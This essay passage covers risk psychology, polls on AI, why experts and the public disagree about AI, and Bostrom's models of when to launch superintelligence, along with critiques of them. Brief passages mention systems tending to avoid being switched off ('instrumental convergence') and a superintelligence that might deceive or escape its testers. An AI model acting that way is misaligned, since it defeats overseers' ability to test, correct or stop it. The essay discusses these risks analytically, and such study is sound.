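In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first. Specialists in risk assessment ranked it twentieth, and their judgements mostly followed the number of people each activity killed in a year.

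To learn what the public was reacting to in a hazard, psychologists had people rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as newness, controllability and the chance of many deaths at once. In "Perception of Risk" (1987), Slovic reported that most of these ratings formed two groups, and that the ratings within each group rose and fell together. The first group, "dread", is high for hazards that people think are uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in who bears the risk. The second, "unknown", is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to do harm. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

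Superintelligence would presumably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. But people can find something unfamiliar without being much afraid of it, as Slovic's respondents did with microwave ovens and saccharin. Accelerationists may therefore be right that an unknowable future needn't put people off, as long as they don't see it as a possible catastrophe. Dread also responds partly to unfairness, which Roeser thinks risk analysts leave out, so it isn't just confusion.

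Slovic's results are correlations between average ratings, so they show which hazards frighten people but not why one person fears a hazard more than another person does. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later found that the qualities Slovic studied explained only about a fifth of the variation in individual judgements.

### News about benefits changes how people judge risks

People who think a technology is very useful usually think it is safe too. This is odd because, if anything, real risks and benefits probably rise together. Hardly anyone would put up with a technology that was both dangerous and useless. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and two colleagues proposed that people base both judgements on their general feeling about the technology. They called this the affect heuristic.

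Researchers gave people short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Some texts described the benefits as high or low, and others did the same for the risks. People who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks to be lower, although the text had told them nothing about risk. The correlation between the two judgements was −0.74, with a wide margin of error (−0.92 to −0.30). In another experiment, people who had to answer quickly showed a stronger link between low risk and high benefit, which is consistent with relying on feeling when there is no time to think.

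The researchers chose what each person read, so these experiments can show cause and effect. Emir Efendić and colleagues later ran a much larger version of the experiment with the texts. They got mostly the same result, except that reading about low benefits didn't make people think the risks were higher.

It is sometimes reasonable to infer lower risks from greater benefits, because a well-run industry may produce both more benefits and fewer accidents. But someone who reads about AI curing cancer may conclude that catastrophe is less likely, even though the article didn't cover whether people can control AI. Someone who reads about extinction may likewise come to doubt the cures without having learned anything about whether AI can produce them.

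### Shocks, coins and film clips

de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, studied uncertainty about something unpleasant. Forty-five volunteers played 320 rounds of a game in which they saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. Whenever a snake appeared, they got a painful electric shock on the hand, whatever they had guessed. The odds changed every 26 to 38 rounds, so the volunteers had to keep relearning them. The researchers used each person's guesses to work out what chance of a shock that person expected.

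Volunteers reported the most stress when they thought the chance of a shock was 50 per cent. The researchers measured uncertainty as the probability of a shock multiplied by the probability of no shock, which is highest at 50 per cent and zero when the shock is certain. Pupil width and sweating also rose with uncertainty, but it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in pupil width and 10 per cent of the variation in skin conductance, a measure of sweating. People whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely also guessed better, with a correlation of 0.37, so stress may help people learn about a threat.

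The experiment by de Berker and colleagues is limited evidence that people find an unpredictable future with AI more stressful than a bad one they can foresee. It distinguished the randomness of each round from ignorance of the odds and from the odds' tendency to change, and randomness alone predicted reported stress best. Cowen's radical uncertainty is much more like ignorance of the odds. Also, the best outcome the volunteers could hope for was to avoid a shock.

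In a 2005 paper, Timothy Wilson and colleagues studied uncertainty about pleasant events. In one experiment, they gave people in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. One version of the card seemed to explain the gift through simple questions and answers, while the other made it harder to understand. Five minutes later, people with the puzzling card were in a better mood. Wilson proposed that people stop thinking about a pleasant event once they have made sense of it. Yet when he described both situations to other people, they overwhelmingly preferred the one with the explanation.

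In four studies published in 2009, Yoav Bar-Anan, Wilson and Daniel Gilbert had people watch pleasant or unpleasant film clips while repeating phrases that expressed either certainty or uncertainty about what was happening. Feeling uncertain made the pleasant clips more pleasant and the unpleasant ones more unpleasant.

If this carries over to AI, unpredictability will make the future more exciting for someone who expects it to be good and more frightening for someone who expects it to be bad. This would help explain why Aaronson and his worried friends could feel so differently about the same language models. But the experiments lasted minutes, and participants could gain at most a dollar.

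### Temperament

Some people find it much harder than others not to know what will happen. Psychologists usually measure this with the Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale, which Mark Freeston and colleagues in Quebec published in 1994. In the common short version, people rate from 1 to 5 how well 12 statements describe them, such as that unforeseen events upset them or that uncertainty stops them from acting. People with high scores tend to worry more and are more likely to have anxiety disorders, but these are correlations, and anxiety could itself make uncertainty harder to bear.

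Some high scorers probably want AI stopped, but others might relieve their discomfort by adopting a confident forecast. Narayanan's "literally zero" and a prediction of certain doom both remove the uncertainty. Questionnaire scores don't always match physical responses. In the snake game, de Berker and colleagues found that people who reported more intolerance of uncertainty had narrower pupils, not wider ones, although the researchers could measure the pupils of only 22 volunteers.

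Research on broader personality traits has found a few weak patterns. In 2024 Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 298 people and asked about their general attitude to AI. Agreeable people and younger people were more positive, while people prone to believing conspiracy theories were more negative. These results don't fit the picture of AI enthusiasts as ruthless risk-takers very well. But most of the participants had probably never thought about superintelligence, and the traits that lead someone to like a chatbot may not lead them to want AI to advance as fast as possible.

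### American opinion, and how wording changes it

According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. The survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. A year earlier, the figures were 50, 10 and 38 per cent.

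Survey answers about AI depend heavily on the options offered. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that had recruited their respondents at random and found more negative than positive answers in all five, though the ratio varied. Pew found nearly six concerned people for each excited one. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 per cent chose harm and 34 per cent chose good, a ratio of less than two to one. Pew offered a middle answer, and many of the people who choose it presumably lean towards optimism when they have to pick a side.

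Changes in wording also make the long-term trend harder to read. In 2021, Pew found that 37 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited, but its question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. Some of the later rise may come from dropping this harmless description. The wording change can't explain why concern among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 40 to 55 per cent between 2024 and 2026.

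In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but the answers are weak evidence of how large they think the risk is.

Americans are more hopeful about some uses of AI than others. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey, 44 per cent expected AI to improve medical care over 20 years, while 19 per cent expected it to do harm. Only 23 per cent thought AI would have a good effect on how people do their jobs. Accelerationists' hopes for medicine are therefore more widely shared than their hopes for work.

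Party makes little difference to overall concern about AI, which Roser puts at 56 per cent among Democrats and 49 per cent among Republicans. Political outlook has more effect on what worries people. American liberals are 31 percentage points more likely than conservatives to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026).

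### Opinion in other countries

Pew Research Center and Gallup, which worked with Microsoft, published surveys of 37 countries in September 2026 with results that appear contradictory. Pew found that more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI in only one country, Israel. In the typical country, 37 per cent were mainly concerned and 41 per cent were equally concerned and excited. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 countries. Cave reported in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that, on average, 72 per cent of people told Gallup they felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41 per cent felt worried, sad or angry.

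The surveys covered different countries, and Gallup's included China and Vietnam, where enthusiasm is very high. But much of the gap comes from the questions. Pew asked people which feeling was stronger. Gallup let them report several feelings and counted curiosity as positive, although people can be curious about something they fear. Since 72 and 41 add up to 113, at least 13 per cent of people, on average, must have reported both positive and negative feelings. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) similarly found excitement and nervousness almost equally common worldwide, and often in the same people.

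Pew and Gallup both find more worry about AI in the rich West. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports typical levels of concern of 40 per cent in high-income countries and 31 per cent in middle-income ones. Levels of excitement were nearly the same in the two groups, at 13 and 14 per cent. In Gallup's survey, 36 per cent of Americans thought AI would mostly help daily life rather than harm it, compared with more than 90 per cent of people in China and Vietnam.

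Wealth alone can't explain this. South Korea is rich, and its people are among the most likely to expect AI to destroy jobs and increase inequality, but 61 per cent are equally concerned and excited, and 21 per cent are mainly excited. Koreans seem to expect serious harms without treating them as decisive. Americans who expect the same job losses are more likely to be mainly concerned.

Accelerationists sometimes suggest that people fear AI because they don't know it. Findings from Germany give this some support. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 26 per cent were mainly concerned, compared with 41 per cent of those who had heard little or nothing. In Gallup's survey of Americans, 68 per cent of daily users were worried, compared with 74 per cent of people who had never used AI, but occasional users were the most worried, at 80 per cent. These are correlations, and people who already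 like AI are more likely to read about it and use it every day.

### Polls on slowing down

Someone who worries about AI may still want it to advance quickly, so pollsters have also asked how fast it should be developed. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 Americans whether they would rather keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

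Groups that want more caution have reported similar results. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72 per cent of American voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. In an autumn 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

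Few Americans seem to be accelerationists, however pollsters word the question, but the size of the majority for caution is less certain. Hardly anyone opposes "safety", and the polls didn't ask respondents to give up anything for it. The result would probably be closer if a poll asked whether people would accept slower AI even if it delayed a cancer drug by five years or put China ahead. All these polls also predate the attack on Hugging Face and the White House's refusal of a slowdown.

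### AI researchers and the public

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In a 2024 survey that The Next Web cites, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Experts may be more hopeful because they know more about what AI can do, because they chose to work on it and their careers depend on it, or both.

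Experts who are hopeful about AI can still take its dangers seriously. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but the median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

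Grace also asked some researchers specifically about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, double the median for the broader question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. If wording can affect specialists' estimates this much, small differences between surveys of P(doom) shouldn't carry much weight.

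The same survey included one of the more direct tests of accelerationist opinion. Researchers chose the pace of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38 per cent wanted faster progress, 35 per cent wanted slower progress, and 27 per cent preferred the current speed. The wish for faster progress, rare among the public, was therefore common among researchers. The answers are now three years old, and the current speed was much slower then than it is today.

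### How people judge extinction

People who worry about AI often assume that everyone would regard extinction as far worse than any other disaster. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They used a thought experiment from philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and the third was far greater than the difference between the first and the second, because only the third ends human history.

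Most respondents did not judge human extinction uniquely bad. They wanted to prevent it, but they saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that killed most people than between that catastrophe and extinction. In one version of the study, only about 23 per cent judged extinction uniquely bad. More did so when the researchers asked about an animal species, described a human extinction that involved less direct harm, or drew attention to the long-term consequences. People seem to concentrate on the deaths and give little thought to the generations who would never be born.

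The largest change came when the researchers told people that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. About 77 per cent then judged extinction uniquely bad. Because the researchers varied the descriptions, this is experimental evidence that people's hopes for the future affect how bad extinction seems to them. The finding is awkward for accelerationists who promise abundance and a civilisation among the stars, because listeners who expect a better future see more reason to avoid losing it.

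Gebru and other critics make a different complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines about catastrophic risks, present-day harms or the benefits of AI, then reported their concerns.

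Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which still worried them more. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry. But the critics also have in mind lawmakers and funders, who do have a fixed amount of time and money. Survey responses to a few headlines can't show how lawmakers and funders divide those resources.

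### Where the arguments part

Accelerationists and people worried about AI often accuse each other of having the wrong values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of their disagreement in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests have included many leading AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break the guests' remarks about AI into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. Then they paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one and had the models find where the two conflicted.

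About 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, and 19 per cent concerned present-day facts, though such facts made up 39 per cent of the premises in these arguments. Only 11 per cent were about what is good or desirable. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems can contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks humanity might not survive the first serious failure.

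Guests on one podcast are not a random sample of any population, and most of them are used to defending their views in public. The models also had to infer what speakers left unsaid, including more than 40 per cent of the value judgements. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but they did not check the later sorting of the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also point out that people's stated reasons may not be the ones that motivate them.

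In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent about eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. So disagreements about facts and forecasts can be almost as hard to resolve as disagreements about values, at least when the evidence that would settle them doesn't exist yet.

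In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that most thought of AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. The experts who worried least also knew least about the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21 per cent of the whole group had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Perhaps learning these ideas makes people worry, but people who already find the worry silly also have little reason to study them, and the survey can't separate these two explanations.

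### Measuring accelerationists themselves

People who tell pollsters they are excited about AI are not necessarily accelerationists. Pew's 9 per cent must include people who just enjoy using a chatbot, and Amodei could truthfully say he is excited while asking for a slower pace. Grace's question about the best speed comes closer to measuring accelerationism, but a researcher may want faster progress for many reasons and may never have heard of e/acc. Fridman interviewed Verdon in December 2023, so Verdon's arguments are presumably among those that Koçak's models processed, but one founder's views can't represent the whole movement.

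A direct study would give the same questionnaires to people who call themselves accelerationists, people who want AI slowed and people with no strong view. It could test popular stereotypes, for instance that accelerationists tolerate uncertainty unusually well, enjoy risk or feel little dread. Recruiting accelerationists would be difficult because so many people used the label anonymously or as a joke. Until someone does such a study, claims about the accelerationist personality rest mostly on the behaviour of a few very vocal people online.

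### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Suppose such a study found that people worried about AI were more anxious than average and that accelerationists were more fond of risk. Each side would probably cite the finding about the other. Neither finding would show that anyone was mistaken, because both anxious people and risk-takers can judge a danger correctly. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from.

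The origin of a belief matters in one way, because a warning is poor evidence if the person would have given it whether or not there was a danger. If an anxious adviser warns about 90 per cent of real dangers and 60 per cent of harmless things, a listener who first put the risk at 10 per cent should raise it only to about 14 per cent after her warning (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54) ≈ 0.14). If a bold adviser reassures people about 90 per cent of harmless things and 60 per cent of real dangers, the listener should lower the risk from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent after his reassurance.

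The listener can therefore discount both advisers, but the anxious one's temperament isn't evidence that AI is safe, and the bold one's isn't evidence that it is dangerous. She can also check any argument either of them gives, and an adviser's nervousness doesn't make an argument less sound.

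## What waiting costs people alive today

One moral argument for speeding up AI is that people are dying now of diseases that better AI might cure, so every delay means more deaths. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's temperament. Marc Andreessen makes it bluntly, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much risk it could justify.

### The claim that delay kills

In his manifesto, Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives". He calls it "a form of murder" when people die because others stopped the development of an AI that could have saved them. His examples of preventable causes of death include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

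Economists who criticise slow drug approval make a similar point. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, newspapers can print the names of the dead. If it approves a good drug two years late, people also die, but nobody can say which people the drug would have saved. The economists call these deaths the "invisible graveyard". Someone who counts only the harm AI does, and not the harm it could have prevented, overlooks the same kind of deaths.

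"Murder" is still the wrong word, because people who want AI tested before its release don't mean to kill anyone. If a mistaken policy that causes deaths were murder, the accusation would apply equally to developers who released a lethal system too early. A policy's effect also depends on which AI it delays. Automatic braking software doesn't need superintelligence, so limits on the largest general models might hardly affect it, although they could delay tools that medical researchers use.

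About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is a little under 0.8 per cent of the world's eight billion people. Suppose, generously to Andreessen, that a safe superintelligence would end death at once, so that a year's delay would mean 62 million deaths. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Andreessen could therefore be right that delay kills, but a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if safety work during that year lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

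### Superintelligence as risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a much more careful case. It surprised many readers because Bostrom's earlier work had done much to make people take existential risk seriously. Bostrom is partly responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

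Some people who worry about superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. He prefers to imagine a patient with severe heart disease. Bypass surgery might kill her, but without it she will probably die within months. If it succeeds, she gains many healthy years. She might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she could die while waiting.

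Bostrom's calculations use a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts possible future people. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible morality.

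His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any year, and someone who kept that chance for ever would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

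(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

Even if launching the AI carried a 90 per cent risk of killing everyone immediately, it would give people an average of 140 years instead of 40.

The limit depends on how much longer and better superintelligence would make people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The limit would rise to 67 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good, and to 93 per cent if life were ten times as good.

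Bostrom told a critic on LessWrong that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He meant only to correct people who assume that any large risk of doom must shorten life expectancy. The model shows that a large risk need not shorten it, if the model's assumptions about medicine are right.

### How long to wait for safer AI

A real decision would also be about when to launch, because safety research may lower the risk. Bostrom's next model has four quantities:

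- m0 is the yearly chance of dying before the launch. It is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.
- m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. It is 1/1,400, or about 0.07 per cent.
- P is the probability that launching now would kill everyone.
- k is the share of that risk which a year of safety work removes.

Suppose people are deciding whether to wait one more year. They get an extra year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the long life they hope for, and 1/1,400 is also m1. Safety work reduces the risk by kP. But each person has a chance m0 of dying during the year. That death costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − P. They should therefore keep waiting as long as

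m1 + kP > m0(1 − P).

If the risk P starts at 50 per cent and falls by k = 10 per cent a year, the first year of waiting gains 0.07 + 5 = 5.07 per cent of the long life and loses 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 per cent, so waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and people who die before the launch miss a better chance at the long life. The gain and loss are equal when P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k), or about 19 per cent, which takes about nine and a half years to reach. Waiting until then raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 900, but the launch still has nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

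If safety work halved the risk every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years, because most of the risk would soon be gone. If it removed 1 per cent of the risk each year, people should launch immediately even at a 50 per cent risk, because a year's work would lower the risk by half a percentage point, less than the 1.25 points lost by waiting. With no safety progress, they should launch even at a 95 per cent risk. If safety research failed, most people who worry about AI would instead ask for a ban.

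Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows their effects when the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| As above, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
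| As above, and extra years matter less in a very long life | 8.4 years | 21% |

Economists use "discounting" to mean giving less weight to benefits that come later. Discounting makes the centuries after a successful launch less valuable, so there is less reason to hurry. It has an even larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 40 remaining years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Many philosophers would reject this discount because they think it is irrational to care less about a year of one's own life just because it comes later. People who reject it should find Bostrom's argument for taking risks stronger.

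A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, since each year of delay is another year without it. But the effect levels off. Even if life became ten times as good, the best wait would still be 4.1 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

The last row allows for people who care more about their next ten years than about ten years in the distant future. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. But he uses a mild adjustment from health economics, under which someone would accept the flip if winning made her remaining years a little over two and a half times as valuable. Many people would presumably still refuse, and they should want to wait longer than 8.4 years.

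Bostrom's death rate also overstates how many people would die during a wait. A constant 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it is about three times the share of people who die each year now, because most people are young. The rate will rise as people now alive grow older. If it is 1 per cent at the time of the decision, the best choice under the same rule is to wait until the risk is about 8 per cent, which takes roughly 18 years, nearly twice as long as the best wait at 2.5 per cent.

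No single launch date would suit everyone. On the original rule, a person with ten years left should want a launch within a month, at a risk of almost 50 per cent, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom adds that poor and miserable people have less to lose. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, should therefore favour an earlier launch. This assumes that the worst off would get the treatments. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, a scenario raised by a LessWrong reader, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

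### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, people could launch superintelligence today and safety research advances at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions and divides the wait into the time before anyone can build such a system and the time between building it and releasing it widely. Before it exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will still apply. Once it exists, they can test the system itself, increase its abilities gradually and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months of this second period, fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several more years, and very little after that.

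If he is right, a month of waiting improves safety most just after engineers build the system. The best pause at that stage usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In several of his scenarios, people should also hurry through the earlier period, because each year of it adds less safety. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also models what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk might be anything from 1 to 99 per cent, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The more dangerous it is, the more likely it is to fail each test. The tests can usually identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. Testing makes pausing more valuable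 because the length of the pause can depend on the results. Bostrom stresses that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to stop after a failed test.

Accelerationists who cite Bostrom in favour of speed now should also accept the pause he advises later, when the system is ready and the commercial pressure to release it is greatest. Bostrom says the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a company that paused for two years would lose its lead. His advice also depends on the system being safe to study. A system that could deceive its testers or escape from them might cause a disaster before anyone had decided to release it.

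### Counting people who may never exist

Bostrom had reached almost the opposite conclusion more than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper argues that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay prevents an enormous number of good lives. Bostrom still concluded that utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, should maximise safety rather than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of that future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion-year future is 10 million years, so he thought that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

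Even on the impersonal view, people shouldn't wait forever, because other dangers remain. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) separates risks that accumulate over time, such as nuclear war, from the single large risk of creating superintelligence. A safe superintelligence might protect people from the accumulating risks. McAleese guessed that each year of alignment research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so they are no reason to hurry. Dangers that people create, such as engineered pandemics, are much larger, but delay still lowers the total risk as long as they add less than about one point a year.

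Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply an existential risk of roughly 7 per cent a century from everything except AI, or 0.07 per cent a year. People who want only to maximise humanity's chance of survival can replace the death rate in the timing rule with this smaller number and ignore the value of an extra year of ordinary life. With the same 50 per cent starting risk and the same safety progress, they should wait about 43 years, until the risk from AI is 0.7 per cent. On Bostrom's assumed death rate, two-thirds of people alive today would have died by then. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still choose dates more than thirty years apart, because one counts only existing people and the other considers only humanity's survival.

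Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. A LessWrong reader changed Bostrom's model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and the same safety progress, people who cared only about themselves should wait eight months and could expect to live 1,120 years. Those willing to give up a tenth should wait 11 years and could still expect 1,008. The longer wait would lower the chance of extinction at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent. If most people care even this much about future generations, Bostrom's case for a very early launch largely disappears.

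### When the benefit is wealth

Accelerationists promise both prosperity and longer lives, but prosperity justifies much less risk than longer lives do. The economist Charles Jones shows why in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). He imagines a planner who can use AI to speed up economic growth but runs the same risk of human extinction each year until she stops.

Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. One more year of AI gains them a tenth of a year's consumption and risks a hundredth of the value of their lives. The gain outweighs the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them compared with staying alive, so they eventually reach this point and should stop using AI.

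How long the planner should run AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before, she should run it for 40 years. Consumption would rise about 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be 33 per cent. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, she should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk is about 4 per cent. Both assumptions are common in economics, and nobody has much evidence about how people would value a 55-fold increase.

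The acceptable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. People who already have plenty may not care much about a second house, but they still want to stay alive. The argument against delay is therefore much stronger when it is about medicine than when it is about abundance, and its strength depends on what AI could do for health.

### Doubts about 1,400 years

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would quickly let everyone live for centuries. Nobody knows whether that is biologically possible, and even good treatments would have to go through trials and reach billions of people. If safe superintelligence had only a 10 per cent chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, and people otherwise got their usual 40, a successful launch would give an average of 176 years. The limit in the simple model would then fall from 97 to 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, it would be 25 per cent.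 The argument still holds under considerable doubt about the medicine, but only because a small chance of an extremely long life outweighs everything else in the calculation. Anyone who distrusts that kind of reasoning also has reason to doubt the 97 per cent figure.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait sensible. If people became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, for example, they might reasonably put off superintelligence for 50 years. A LessWrong reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, even though they are the obvious alternative to taking the risk. Bostrom doesn't seem to have answered. But he told another reader, who favoured cryonics (freezing people's bodies in the hope of reviving them later), that longevity medicine has advanced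 slowly so far and that progress in it would be a good way to push back the best launch date. Someone who accepts his reasoning therefore has a strong reason to fund research on ageing, whatever happens to AI.

His models also treat everyone's death as the worst result. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that a few powerful people might control an obedient superintelligence and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Living for 1,400 years would make that worse. The surgery comparison leaves out this danger, since a failed operation can't leave the patient enslaved.

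### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström admires much of Bostrom's earlier work but finds the 2026 paper reckless. One of his main complaints is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which he thinks even he might find excessive. But he wants at least "a solid majority of the world's population" to agree before anyone builds it.

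Bostrom hasn't answered Häggström directly, but he replied to a similar complaint on LessWrong. He thinks people can study the best date for superintelligence without settling who should choose it, just as a doctor can work out the risks of an operation even though the patient decides whether to have it. He added that the real decision will probably come from a far from ideal process, so it is useful to know which way people should try to push it.

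This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on the result. The heart patient, like L. A. Paul's would-be vampire, risks her own life, whereas AI developers would be risking everyone else's too. Consent matters more because the models show that old and young people would want very different dates. People who die during a delay haven't agreed to it either, as Bostrom could reply, and their loss matters. But failing to provide a treatment that nobody has yet invented is usually less serious than exposing people to a deadly risk without asking them.

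Bostrom says in a footnote that P could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Another LessWrong reader noticed that the simple model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would find the second plan monstrous. Yet it would leave survivors who could have children, so a person who cares about future generations should think the first is even worse. Bostrom replied that choosing people to kill may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. That is plausible, but then life expectancy alone isn't enough to determine whether a launch is permissible.

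### What people want

Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom measures. He expects that if people were asked how large a chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they wouldn't name even 1 per cent and would think the question crazy. A 2013 Pew survey gives his view some support. It found that 56 per cent of Americans said they would not want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, while 38 per cent said they would.

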